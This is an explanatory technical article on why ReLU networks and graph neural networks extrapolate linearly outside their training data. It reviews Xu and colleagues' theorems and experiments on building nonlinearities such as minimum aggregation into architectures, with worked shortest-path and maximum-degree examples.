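# Building a task's nonlinearities into a neural network's architecture or inputs so that it extrapolates on algorithmic tasks

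## Algorithmic tasks, extrapolation and the networks involved

An algorithmic task is a problem that a fixed procedure solves exactly for inputs of any length and numbers of any size, such as adding a column of figures, sorting a list, or finding the shortest route between two towns. A neural network starts without such a procedure. Training adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs match a set of worked examples. On algorithmic tasks the match is often close to perfect, but the same network can be badly wrong on inputs that are longer, or contain larger numbers, than the examples.

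Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, tested extrapolation on arithmetic. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item while keeping a memory, to total two parts of a sequence of numbers and then add the totals. On their error scale, 0 is a perfect answer and 100 is no better than an untrained network. The LSTM scored 0.0 on fresh inputs from the training range and 96.1 outside it. With multiplication as the last step, the scores were 0.0 and 98.2. Small networks that had learned to copy numbers between −5 and 5 made errors that grew steeply outside that range. In a version of the arithmetic test that presented all the numbers at once, a linear layer on its own, which can only take weighted sums, added perfectly inside and outside the training range but could not learn to multiply even inside it.

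Eight years later, the gap remains for networks that learn arithmetic from scratch. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, extrapolate only to numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, even after years of work on input formats and intermediate scratchpads.

The linear layer's odd record fits an explanation that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Trained networks can carry linear steps beyond the training range, but not most nonlinear ones. A nonlinearity here is any operation other than a weighted sum plus a constant, such as a minimum, a product or a comparison. They propose building the task's nonlinear operations into the network's architecture or inputs, so that training only has to find linear steps. Researchers disagree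 about whether this is enough for correct extrapolation, and about whether it is necessary.

### What counts as extrapolation

Interpolation means predicting correctly on inputs from the range that the training data covers. Extrapolation means predicting correctly on inputs outside that range. Xu and colleagues make the second idea precise. Let g be the true function, f the trained network, and D the support of the training distribution, that is, the set of inputs that could have turned up in training. Let P be a distribution over inputs that lie in the wider domain of the task but not in D. Then

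extrapolation error = the expected value of ℓ(f(x), g(x)) when x comes from P,

where ℓ is a loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and truth. A network extrapolates well if this number is small. Much depends on P, which the experimenter chooses: a network can look good just past the edge of D and hopeless further out.

It also matters whether the inputs or the outputs fall outside the training range. In *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022), a Transformer learned to add pairs of numbers between 500 and 1500. It got some sums right when one or both numbers were outside that range, but only when the total stayed between 1000 and 3000, the smallest and largest totals in the training data.

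Two kinds of departure from the training data matter most for algorithmic tasks. Under size shift, the test inputs have more elements than the training inputs, such as longer lists or bigger graphs. Under value shift, the test inputs contain numbers outside the training range. *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) calls these length generalization and value generalization, and treats success on the latter as the clearest evidence that a network has learned a rule rather than a lookup table. Graph tasks can also involve unseen structure, where the test graphs have a different shape from the training graphs, such as dense graphs when the network was trained on simple chains.

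### Multilayer perceptrons and graph neural networks

Most of this work uses a ReLU multilayer perceptron (MLP) as its basic trained component. The network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies max(0, z) to each result, and repeats this for a few layers before a final weighted sum. Since max(0, z) is 0 for negative z and z for positive z, the whole network computes a piecewise linear function, whose graph is made of flat pieces joined at creases.

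A ReLU MLP can represent some nonlinear operations exactly. The minimum of two numbers a and b equals b − max(0, b − a), which a few units can compute for numbers of any size. But training may not find the weights that do this. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error on the examples. Many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and nothing in the examples distinguishes the ones that stay correct elsewhere. In practice, the outputs of ReLU MLPs become linear soon after the inputs leave the range of the training data, because of both gradient descent and the flat pieces that make up the network's function.

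A graph neural network (GNN) applies MLPs to a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Each node u carries a list of numbers, h[k][u], after k rounds of updating. In one round, every neighbour v of u sends a message, which an MLP computes from the states of both nodes and the edge's own feature w(v,u), such as its length. The node then combines the messages:

h[k][u] = sum over neighbours v of MLP(h[k−1][u], h[k−1][v], w(v,u))

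If the task calls for one answer about the whole graph, the network combines all the nodes after the last round, K, and applies a further MLP:

output = MLP(sum over all nodes u of h[K][u])

The aggregation combines the messages at a node, and the readout combines all nodes into a single output. Both are sums here, as is common, but either can be a maximum or minimum instead. Neither has trainable weights. Because a GNN applies the same MLP to every edge, it can run on a graph of any size, though its answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

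### Dynamic programming and a four-node example

Many algorithms that researchers try to teach to GNNs belong to dynamic programming, the method of solving a problem by repeatedly updating the answers to smaller subproblems. The standard example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths. Write d[k][u] for the length of the shortest route from a source to node u that uses at most k edges. Then

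d[k][u] = min over neighbours v of d[k−1][v] + w(v,u)

To find the best route to u, the algorithm adds each neighbour's best distance so far to the length of the edge from that neighbour to u, and keeps the smallest total. Each node also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0, so the algorithm keeps a good route once it finds one.

Four towns, S, A, B and T, are joined by two-way roads of these lengths: S–A 1, S–B 4, A–B 2, A–T 5 and B–T 1. The source is S, so at the start only S has a finite distance.

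| | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| After round 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In round 3, T compares its current value of 5 with 1 + 5 = 6 through A and 3 + 1 = 4 through B, and keeps the 4. The best route is S–A–B–T, even though S has a direct road to B and the route through A alone uses fewer roads. The additions are linear. The minimum is the only nonlinear operation in the procedure, and it occurs at the step where a GNN performs its aggregation.

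The same graph also shows the difference between aggregation and readout when the task is to find the maximum degree, the number of neighbours of the best-connected node. If every message is 1, summing the messages at each node gives 2 for S and T and 3 for A and B. A maximum readout then returns the correct answer, 3, while a sum readout returns 10.

If every road becomes ten times longer, Bellman-Ford returns 40 for T with no change to the rule. This is an easy value shift. A ReLU network without constant terms multiplies its output by ten when its whole input is multiplied by ten, so it would pass this test without having learned anything about larger graphs. Size shift is hard to isolate because distances keep growing along a long chain of towns. A network trained only on short chains therefore has to handle unfamiliar numbers internally, even when every road has a familiar length. It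 also has to run for more rounds, and an error in an early round affects all the later ones.

Xu and colleagues' shortest-path experiment changed graph structure, size and edge weights between training and testing. They trained on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge weights from 1 to 5, drawn from one family at a time (chains, cycles, trees and so on), and tested on random graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with weights up to 10. But they picked source and target nodes close enough for three rounds of updating to suffice, so the larger test graphs did not need more rounds.

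### Hints, benchmarks and error measures

A network can learn from inputs and final answers alone, or also from hints, which are an algorithm's recorded intermediate states used as extra training targets. For the four towns, the hints would be the rows of the table above. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, write the usual training objective as the loss on the final output plus the sum of the hint losses over all steps. During training the network may receive the true hints, but at test time it has to continue from its own predictions.

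Sorting is the clearest case for hints. Every correct sorting algorithm gives the same output for the same list, so a network can learn whether to follow insertion sort or quicksort only from the intermediate states.

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of training standard. Its dataset, CLRS-30, covers thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, including sorting, searching, string matching and shortest paths, all represented as graphs with hints. Networks are trained on inputs of 16 nodes and tested on inputs of 64. A GNN that passed messages between all pairs of nodes scored above 90% on nearly all tasks at the training size but averaged 45% at the larger size, where the best of the original models averaged 51%. Later models have surpassed these scores.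 The method in Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning* executes several algorithms perfectly by restricting node and edge states to a fixed finite set.

CLRS-30 tests size shift but hardly tests value shift. Its input numbers all lie between 0 and 1 in both training and testing, and its designers left out tasks with numerical outputs because scoring them is ambiguous. For shortest paths, the network has to name each node's predecessor on the route (B for T, A for B), not the distance.

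Fourfold growth is also modest, and *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) goes further. CLRS-30 connects every node to every other, so memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. SALSA-CLRS keeps only the graph's real edges, which allows training on at most 16 nodes and testing on up to 1,600. It covers six graph algorithms and three types of graph, two of which never appear in training, so it also tests unseen structure. On Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, the best model got 99.6% of nodes right at the training size. At 1,600 nodes it got 92.2% on the type of graph used in training and 51.0% on Delaunay graphs, which are flat, map-like meshes. Hints did not help consistently.

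Node accuracy makes a network look better than it is on large graphs. For breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, one model still got 99.2% of nodes right on 1,600-node graphs. That leaves about thirteen wrong nodes per graph, and Minder and colleagues found that almost no large graph was entirely correct.

Where the output is a number, Xu and colleagues report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the gap between prediction and true value as a percentage of the true value, ignoring sign and averaged over the test set. If a network answers 5 instead of 4 for the distance to T, its error is 25%. An answer of 50 instead of 40 on the tenfold graph is also 25% off. MAPE is meant to treat these errors equally, whereas squared error would be a hundred times larger for the second. But MAPE becomes very large when the true value is near zero, and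 a small average does not show that any answer was exact. The experiments in *Neural Status Registers* (2020) avoid these problems by counting the predictions that fall within a tight interval around the target.

### Three views

Xu and colleagues hold that a network extrapolates when its designer supplies the task's nonlinearities and leaves the trained parts only linear steps to learn. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, set a stricter condition, that the computation a model runs after training must match the structure of the process that generated the data, because any step that only approximates it will produce errors outside the training range. Papazov and colleagues argue instead that a general network that tracks a state and can read and write on an unlimited workspace will learn the whole rule from a record of an expert's actions, with none of the task's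 operations built in.

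## How ReLU networks behave outside their training data

A ReLU MLP continues in a straight line outside its training range, whatever curve it fitted within that range. Xu and colleagues therefore leave only linear steps for the trained parts to learn.

### A chain of straight pieces

In a network with one input x and one hidden layer, the flat pieces are straight segments joined end to end. Each hidden unit, max(0, wx + b), adds at most one bend, at x = −b/w. Beyond the last bend, no unit switches on or off, so the network's output follows a single line. Extra layers and inputs add many more creases, but their number is finite, so every ray through the input space eventually enters a flat piece that it never leaves.

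Inside the training range the segments are short enough to pass for a curve. On a curve f, a segment of width h that meets the curve at both ends misses it in between by up to

h² · max|f″| / 8

where f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Letting the segments cross the curve, instead of meeting it at their ends, can halve this error at best. Rocha and colleagues trained 24 networks of eight different widths and found largest errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times that optimum. More data moved the bends to better places and added hardly any. When networks with twelve hidden units fitted x² between −3 and 3, going from 5 training points to 150 raised the number of bends in use only from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Errors of that size disappear in an average score, though Rocha and colleagues count them as failures, since their condition demands an exact computation inside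 the training range as well.

Outside the training range, no data determine where a ReLU network's output should bend. Suppose a network learns x² on inputs up to 2. The curve has slope 4 at x = 2, so a network that continues with that slope predicts 4x − 4 for larger inputs.

| x | True value x² | Prediction 4x − 4 | Error as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 11% |
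| 5 | 25 | 16 | 36% |
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 396 | 96% |

A real network's final slope will usually be a little different. If its last segment runs from 1.5 to 2, the slope is 3.5 and the prediction at 10 is 32. No slope keeps the predictions accurate far outside the training data, because a line meets a parabola at two points at most.

### Theorem 1: very wide networks straighten too

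The crease-counting argument has two gaps. The last crease might lie far beyond the training data, and the network could in principle bend correctly until then. The argument also fails for an infinitely wide network, which has infinitely many creases and so may not have a last one. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues covers the infinitely wide case and gives a rate at which the network approaches linear behavior.

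Its setting is the NTK regime, named after the neural tangent kernel. The network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a suitable scale, and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. A training step on one example x′ also changes the prediction at every other input x, by an amount that depends on the kernel

NTK(x, x′) = ⟨∂f(x)/∂θ, ∂f(x′)/∂θ⟩

This is the overlap between the two predictions' sensitivities to the weights θ. In an ordinary network the kernel shifts as the weights change. In the NTK regime it stays constant, and the trained network then makes the same predictions as regression with that kernel:

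f(x) = [NTK(x, x₁), …, NTK(x, xₙ)] · K⁻¹ · y

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and y holds the training targets.

Xu and colleagues base their proof on an equivalent description of the trained network, in which each input x is replaced by an infinitely long list of features. Among all the weightings of these features that fit the training data exactly, the trained network uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. In a two-layer ReLU network, which has one hidden layer and an output layer, every random direction w contributes two features, x itself and the number w·x. Both are set to zero when w·x is negative.

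Points on a ray from the origin have the form x = tv, where v is a fixed direction and t is the distance from the origin. The network appends a constant 1 to its input, so gate w is open when w·[tv, 1] ≥ 0. Dividing by t turns this into w·[v, 1/t] ≥ 0. As t grows, 1/t goes to zero, and each gate eventually stays open or closed, depending only on v. From then on, every feature is linear in t, and so is the prediction.

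The share of gates still to flip is proportional to the angle between [v, 1/t] and [v, 0], which is smaller than a constant divided by t. A gate that flips far out switches a large feature on or off, but the flips thin out at roughly 1/t² per unit of distance, fast enough to make up for it. The result is that, for any step h > 0,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞

and the gap between the two sides falls below any chosen ε once t is of the order of 1/ε. Doubling the distance halves the bound on the remaining error in the slope.

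The limiting slope β_v depends on the training data and can differ between directions. The constants in the convergence rate also depend on the data and the direction, so the theorem alone does not determine how close to the data the network becomes nearly linear. The evidence on that distance comes from experiments.

### What trained networks did

Xu and colleagues trained ordinary finite networks, with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, on four kinds of nonlinear function of one, two or eight variables. There were over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each trained network they picked 5,000 random directions, read off 100 predictions between the edge of the training range and a point ten times that range further out, and fitted a line to them. R-squared, which equals 1 for a perfect line, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. (They write "always" in the main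 text and give the 96% in an appendix.)

The 0.99 threshold is slightly less strict than it sounds. A perfect parabola sampled the same way, from x = 1 to x = 11, would score about 0.96, and a perfect square root about 0.98. A score above 0.99 is enough to distinguish a line from either curve, but a small bend just past the edge of the training data would barely lower the score.

The straight-line predictions were wrong for three of the four kinds of target, namely quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. Networks with suitable training settings correctly extrapolated the fourth, the L1 norm |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_d|. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which concerns rays from the origin. Although the L1 norm is not a weighted sum of its inputs, it is a straight line along every such ray, because the L1 norm of tv is t times the L1 norm of v. All its creases pass through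 the origin, inside the training data, so the training examples contain the information needed to find the right slope in each direction.

The same check can be applied to the nonlinear operations that algorithms use. The minimum of two numbers is linear along every ray, since min(ta, tb) = t · min(a, b), while a product grows as t² and an inverse square shrinks as 1/t². Theorem 1 therefore implies that a ReLU MLP cannot learn to multiply numbers of any size, but it does not rule out learning the minimum. To extrapolate the minimum, the network must learn the correct slope in every direction, and Xu and colleagues found that success on targets of this type was more sensitive to the training settings.

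Rocha and colleagues add that the training data must cover every kink in the target function. A ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval around zero extrapolates with essentially no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if the training data cover only three of the teeth, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

### When a linear target comes out right

Ordinary linear regression can learn a linear function of d variables exactly from d linearly independent examples. A ReLU MLP needs more examples because it can represent many more functions. Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues shows that 2d examples can be enough. If the training set contains d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives, a two-layer ReLU network trained in the NTK regime learns a linear target β·x exactly, for every input.

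The training set includes the negatives because x and −x open opposite gates, so an example at x doesn't constrain the features that are active only at −x. In the proof, each input opens exactly half of the gates, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares gives every gate a combined weight of 2β, so the open gates add up to β·x. Xu and colleagues checked the lemma by computing the kernel regression directly on 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

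Instead of hand-picked examples, Theorem 2 requires the support of the training distribution to contain a connected region that every ray from the origin crosses, such as a cube centred on the origin. Under this condition, the learned function converges in probability to β·x as the number of examples grows.

To test the condition, Xu and colleagues trained finite networks on linear functions of 1, 2 or 32 variables, with training inputs between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10, and test inputs up to 20 or 50. Errors were small when the training data covered every direction, but much larger when the first variable was always 0.1 or when some variables were only positive or only negative. Linear regression would also fail when a variable never changes, because the data can't determine its coefficient. It could still learn from one-sided data, so the ReLU network needs more varied data in that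 case because it is more flexible. Xu and colleagues see the same problem in spurious correlations. For example, if camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, some combinations of features are missing.

The one-sided experiment has limited relevance to algorithmic tasks. Its test inputs had both signs, so its errors reflect both larger numbers and directions absent from training. In a shortest-path problem, distances and road lengths are positive in both training and testing. Theorem 2 gives no guarantee for that case, and the experiment does not show how much the missing directions increase error when no test inputs lie in them.

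### Other activation functions

ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines because their activation function is max(0, z), and networks with other activations extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues tried the cosine, the square, and tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Each network extrapolated well on targets that resembled its activation and badly on others, though each had limits even on similar targets.

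- **Tanh** networks needed a wide training range to extrapolate a tanh target. The range in the experiment was −100 to 100, and tanh is already within 1% of its final value at 3, so extrapolating mostly meant continuing a flat line.
- **Square** activations extrapolated quadratic targets in two-layer networks but not in four-layer ones. Each further layer squares again, so a network with four layers computes a polynomial of degree eight.
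- **Cosine** networks were so hard to train on high-dimensional data that Xu and colleagues kept to targets of one or two variables and left out the networks that had not fitted the training data.

Training data cannot determine which activation is right. As *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out, for any finite training window there are infinitely many processes that agree inside it to any fixed tolerance and differ arbitrarily outside. For example, a polynomial can match sin x between −π and π to within any chosen tolerance, but only sin x is periodic. Choosing an activation therefore means assuming a shape for the target function in advance.

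The activation of a single unit can also be a poor guide to how the whole network extrapolates. GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that many Transformers use, is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones, so a single unit grows in only one direction. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, and outside that range its output grew in both directions. The 34 units with positive input weights together produced the right-hand tail, with slope 5.50, and the 30 with negative weights produced the left-hand tail, with slope −5.93. The network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000.

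Fourteen of the fifteen GELU networks they trained at various widths behaved this way, and in the exception every input weight had ended up positive. A network of sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network was the closest of the three to the true curve, since two opposite slopes approximate a parabola fairly well over a short distance.

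### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 assumes a two-layer ReLU network of infinite width. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, calls this a simplified setting and adds that similar results hold empirically for more general MLPs, though she is one of Xu's co-authors and relies on the same experiments. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) provide separate support in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They show that in infinitely wide ReLU networks of any depth, the kernel grows in proportion to the input once the input is large, so predictions again grow linearly. They also trained finite networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Outside the data, each network continued the local trend in a straight line.

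The infinite-width assumption limits these results, because features in the NTK regime stay as they were at the start of training, whereas real networks often adapt theirs to the task. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), which studies training problems nested one inside another, found that networks with small starting weights adapted their features and reached a lower test loss than networks with large ones, which stayed in the NTK regime. It did not test extrapolation. Even with feature learning, a finite ReLU network has a finite number of creases, so it still becomes linear far enough out in any direction. But feature learning can change the slopes, so the guarantees of Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 for linear targets do not automatically carry over.

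The theorem also covers only what happens as inputs move away from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, moves the training data infinitely far from the origin and tests near it. The same kind of network then extrapolates quadratically, though not necessarily with the right quadratic. This does not contradict Theorem 1, but it suggests that a network trained only on very large numbers could go wrong on small ones in a different way.

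A larger exception is layer normalization, a standard part of Transformers. For each input, it rescales a layer's values to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so making the input ten times larger has little effect on later layers. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide fully connected network keeps its predictions bounded, however far the input is from the training data. They extend the bound to other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalization, including those with attention, which Transformers use to weigh the parts of an input against one another.

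In their finite networks, the outputs levelled off soon after the data ended, even when the target was a straight line. Levelling off can be the safer error. On proteins larger than any in training, networks with layer normalization predicted a structural measure with an R-squared of 0.50, against 0.31 without it. But levelling off is a handicap for a network that should extend addition to larger numbers, because it removes the linear continuation that Xu and colleagues rely on. For a similar reason, Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim that errors grow without bound to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization. They cite work by Kang and colleagues in which networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant answer on unfamiliar data.

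Units that multiply can make a network's output grow faster than linearly outside the training data, because the product of two quantities that are each linear along a ray is quadratic along that ray. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) covers polynomial networks, which multiply lists of numbers entry by entry (the Hadamard product). It reports a theorem that these networks can extrapolate to nonlinear functions in the NTK regime, with ReLU activations or with none. The experiments with square activations suggest that this extrapolation depends on choosing the right polynomial degree.

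## First view: build in the nonlinearity and let the network learn linear steps

Few algorithmic tasks are linear from input to answer, but many algorithms consist mostly of additions, with a minimum or a comparison at a few fixed places. Xu and colleagues' proposal depends on this structure, because it leaves the designer only a few nonlinear operations to build in.

### Linear algorithmic alignment

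Their formal statement concerns a true function f on a domain X and a network N that contains m MLPs. Suppose there are m linear functions g₁, …, gₘ such that N computes f once each gᵢ takes the place of the corresponding MLP. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a set of training examples from some region D, smaller than X, on which gradient descent with squared loss produces a function f̂ with

‖f̂ − f‖ < ε

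Xu and colleagues define a condition called linear algorithmic alignment, which a network meets if replacing its MLPs with suitable weighted sums would make it correct. They hypothesize that training such a network on examples from only part of the domain can bring it close to correct on the whole domain, and they prove this for one task.

The hypothesis guarantees only that a suitable training set exists. It does not specify how large that set is or how to find it, and an ordinary sample of training data may not contain it. A network with the right operation built in can therefore fail after training on one particular set without contradicting the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute by experiment. The hypothesis also does not rule out extrapolation by a network that lacks the alignment. The argument against such networks depends on Theorem 1.

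A draft of the hypothesis that Xu and colleagues reproduce in their slides covered only GNNs and dynamic programming, while the published version covers any network with MLP modules. In the published prose the steps may be "nearly linear", but the formal condition requires linear functions that reproduce f. This difference matters for large numbers because, on an unbounded domain, a slope that is wrong by 0.1% eventually causes an error bigger than any fixed ε.

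### The earlier version, for interpolation

The idea grew out of a framework for interpolation. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain why some architectures learn reasoning tasks well and others do not, although all of them can represent the solutions. A GNN with sum aggregation can approximate any continuous, order-independent function of a set of limited size, and a large enough MLP can represent anything a GNN can. So the difference must lie in how many examples each architecture needs.

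Their measure starts from sample complexity, C(f, ε, δ). This is the smallest number of examples from which a module learns f to within ε on a share of more than 1 − δ of inputs from the training distribution. A network with n modules is (M, ε, δ)-algorithmically aligned with a task if there are functions f₁, …, fₙ that solve the task when they take the place of the modules, and if

n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M

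A small M means that every step is easy to learn. Unlike linear algorithmic alignment, this framework allows the steps to be nonlinear. One of the paper's examples is the sum of (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² over all pairs of ℓ objects. A GNN's module only has to learn (x − y)² for a single pair, because the network does the summing. An MLP that reads all the objects at once has to learn the whole double sum, and its sample-complexity bound is larger by a factor of order ℓ². The GNN is therefore well aligned with this task for interpolation. But (x − y)² grows quadratically along a ray, so by Theorem 1 a ReLU module that has learned it will be inaccurate on large inputs.

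The 2019 theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, M examples are enough for the whole network to learn the task, up to constant factors in ε and δ. One assumption is that the modules train one after another, each with correct labels for its own step, much like hints. The paper acknowledges that such labels are not available in practice and relies on experiments for evidence about ordinary training.

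In one of these experiments, GNNs learned a variant of the shortest-path problem in which the travel costs followed an unknown rule. Standard Bellman-Ford would need seven rounds, but a GNN with four rounds reached 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for one with seven. Xu and colleagues attribute this in the 2019 paper to alignment with a faster version of the algorithm. A network can thus align with any procedure that gives the right answers, even one its designer did not have in mind. All these GNNs used sum aggregation, which was good enough to find shortest paths on data like the training data.

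*Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) later made the correspondence between GNNs and dynamic programming more precise. It describes both computations with diagrams and redefines alignment as a match between the network's diagram and that of the target class of algorithms. It credits the original result with making GNNs the central method for teaching networks to execute algorithms.

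### Why a sum is a poor substitute for a minimum

For extrapolation, the choice between a sum and a minimum matters much more. With minimum aggregation, one round of a GNN is

h[k][u] = min over neighbours v of MLP(h[k−1][u], h[k−1][v], w(v,u))

If the states hold distances, this is the Bellman-Ford update when the MLP returns h[k−1][v] + w(v,u), a weighted sum with weight 0 on the node's own state and weight 1 on each of the other two inputs. In the last round of the four-town example, T's candidates are 4, 5 and 6, and the minimum is the 4 from B. If the road from B to T were 100 long, the candidate from B would be 103 and the minimum would be 5. An MLP that has learned to add can produce the 103 even if no road in training was longer than 5.

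The task in Xu and colleagues' experiment is slightly harder than this because nodes start with markers for the source and the target instead of distances. The network has to turn "not the source" into a number larger than any real distance. A linear step can do this with a large fixed constant, but this works only for distances below that constant.

If the GNN adds its messages instead, the sum alone cannot return the minimum, and some further operation has to follow it. When a node has one neighbour and the route through it has length a, the node's new state should be a, so the message must be a. When the node has two identical neighbours, each giving a route of length a, the MLP produces the same message twice and the sum is 2a, although the minimum is still a. No message function gets both cases right unless a is 0.

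In a GNN with several rounds, the MLP of the next round can supply that operation. One way to combine the two MLPs is the soft-min formula, which the 2019 paper gives in its version for the maximum:

min(a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ −(1/β) · log(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₙ))

The MLP before the sum has to learn the exponential, and the MLP after it has to learn the logarithm. The result underestimates the true minimum by at most log(n)/β, so a larger β gives a closer approximation. For T's three candidates, 4, 5 and 6, the formula gives 3.59 with β = 1 and 4.00 with β = 10.

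Neither function is linear, and the logarithm causes more trouble. With β = 1, a node with a single neighbour, and training distances of up to 5, the sum that reaches the second MLP is never smaller than e^(−5), about 0.0067. A distance of 10 produces a sum of about 0.00005, far below anything seen in training, and −log x grows without limit as x approaches zero. Even if the first MLP has learned the exponential perfectly, a second MLP that continues −log x along its tangent at the edge of the training data can never output more than 6, however long the route is.

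| True distance | Soft-min with exact functions | Logarithm continued along its tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.00 |

A trained network would have a somewhat different slope, but every straight line has a finite value at zero. Raising β improves the approximation of the minimum inside the training range but lowers the ceiling, to 5.1 at β = 10.

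There are other ways to recover a minimum from a sum. Jegelka cites a theorem that sums of vectors, with continuous functions applied before and after, can represent every continuous function of a set of up to M numbers only if the vectors have at least M entries. In a GNN, the vectors are the messages, and M is the largest number of neighbours a node can have. The MLPs in Xu and colleagues' experiments were 256 units wide and no test graph had more than 100 nodes, so the networks were wide enough to represent the minimum. The difficulty was learning functions that stay correct outside the training range.

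### Maximum degree

Xu and colleagues prove their hypothesis for only one task, finding the maximum degree of a graph, which is dynamic programming with a single round.

Xu and colleagues derive from Theorem 1 that GNNs with sum aggregation and sum readout do not extrapolate well on this task (Corollary 1). In a GNN with one round and identical node features, for example, every message is the same, so each node's state is proportional to its degree. The readout adds up these states, so the final MLP receives only the total degree, which is twice the number of edges. A chain of four nodes and a star with three arms both have a total degree of 6, but their maximum degrees are 2 and 3. With more rounds, an MLP could transform each node's degree before the readout sum, but it would have to learn something like the exponential in the soft-min formula and would have the same trouble outside the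 training range.

A maximum readout removes the problem, provided the training graphs are varied enough. Theorem 3 specifies how varied. For each training graph, take four numbers:

- the maximum degree
- the minimum degree
- the maximum degree times the number of nodes that have it
- the minimum degree times the number of nodes that have it

If these vectors span four dimensions and all nodes carry the same feature, a one-layer GNN with maximum readout trained in the NTK regime learns the maximum degree. The proof uses a simplified GNN without ReLU. The result does not follow directly from the one for linear targets, because the training data has labels only for whole graphs, not for the outputs of the MLP inside the GNN.

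The minimum degree matters because each unit of the network takes its own maximum over the nodes. A unit that multiplies the degrees by a negative weight gets its largest value from the node with the smallest degree.

Four small graphs are enough to meet the condition.

| Graph | Max degree | Min degree | Max × its count | Min × its count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four towns | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
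| Chain of three nodes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Star with three arms | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

These rows are linearly independent (their determinant is −8). Under the theorem's assumptions, a network trained on only these four graphs would return the correct maximum degree for a graph of any size.

Regular graphs, in which every node has the same degree C, don't meet this condition, however many there are. In a regular graph with n nodes, the maximum and minimum degree are both C and all n nodes have that degree, so the vector is (C, C, Cn, Cn). This equals C · (1, 1, 0, 0) + Cn · (0, 0, 1, 1), so these vectors span at most two dimensions. The failure is easy to see for cycles, where every node has degree 2. Every training label is then 2, so a network that always answers 2 fits the data perfectly. Chains and ladders aren't regular, but beyond the shortest lengths their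 maximum and minimum degrees don't change with length, and each family's vectors also span only two dimensions.

The condition is sufficient but apparently not necessary. Complete graphs, where every node neighbours every other, are regular with C = n − 1, so they violate it. Yet Xu and colleagues list them among the training sets from which Theorem 3 predicts their networks will extrapolate, and the measured error was only 0.1%. Unlike cycles, complete graphs of different sizes at least have different maximum degrees.

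### The two architecture experiments

For maximum degree, Xu and colleagues trained GNNs with one round and sum aggregation on 5,000 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes, drawn from one family at a time. They tested them on 2,500 random graphs of 50 to 100 nodes, in which any two nodes shared an edge with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The networks differed only in their readout, which was a maximum or a sum. For shortest paths, they trained GNNs with three rounds on 10,000 graphs and tested them on graphs with more nodes and longer edges. According to the appendix, every network in this experiment had a minimum readout and only the aggregation varied, between minimum and sum, but the main text describes the weaker network as having a sum readout.

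Both experiments used validation graphs from the training distribution to choose which checkpoint to keep, so the extrapolation data did not influence that choice. The errors are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE).

| Task | Operation in the network | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | Maximum readout | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum degree | Sum readout | 6.5 | 70.6 |
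| Shortest path | Minimum aggregation | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shortest path | Sum aggregation | 6.1 | 43.8 |

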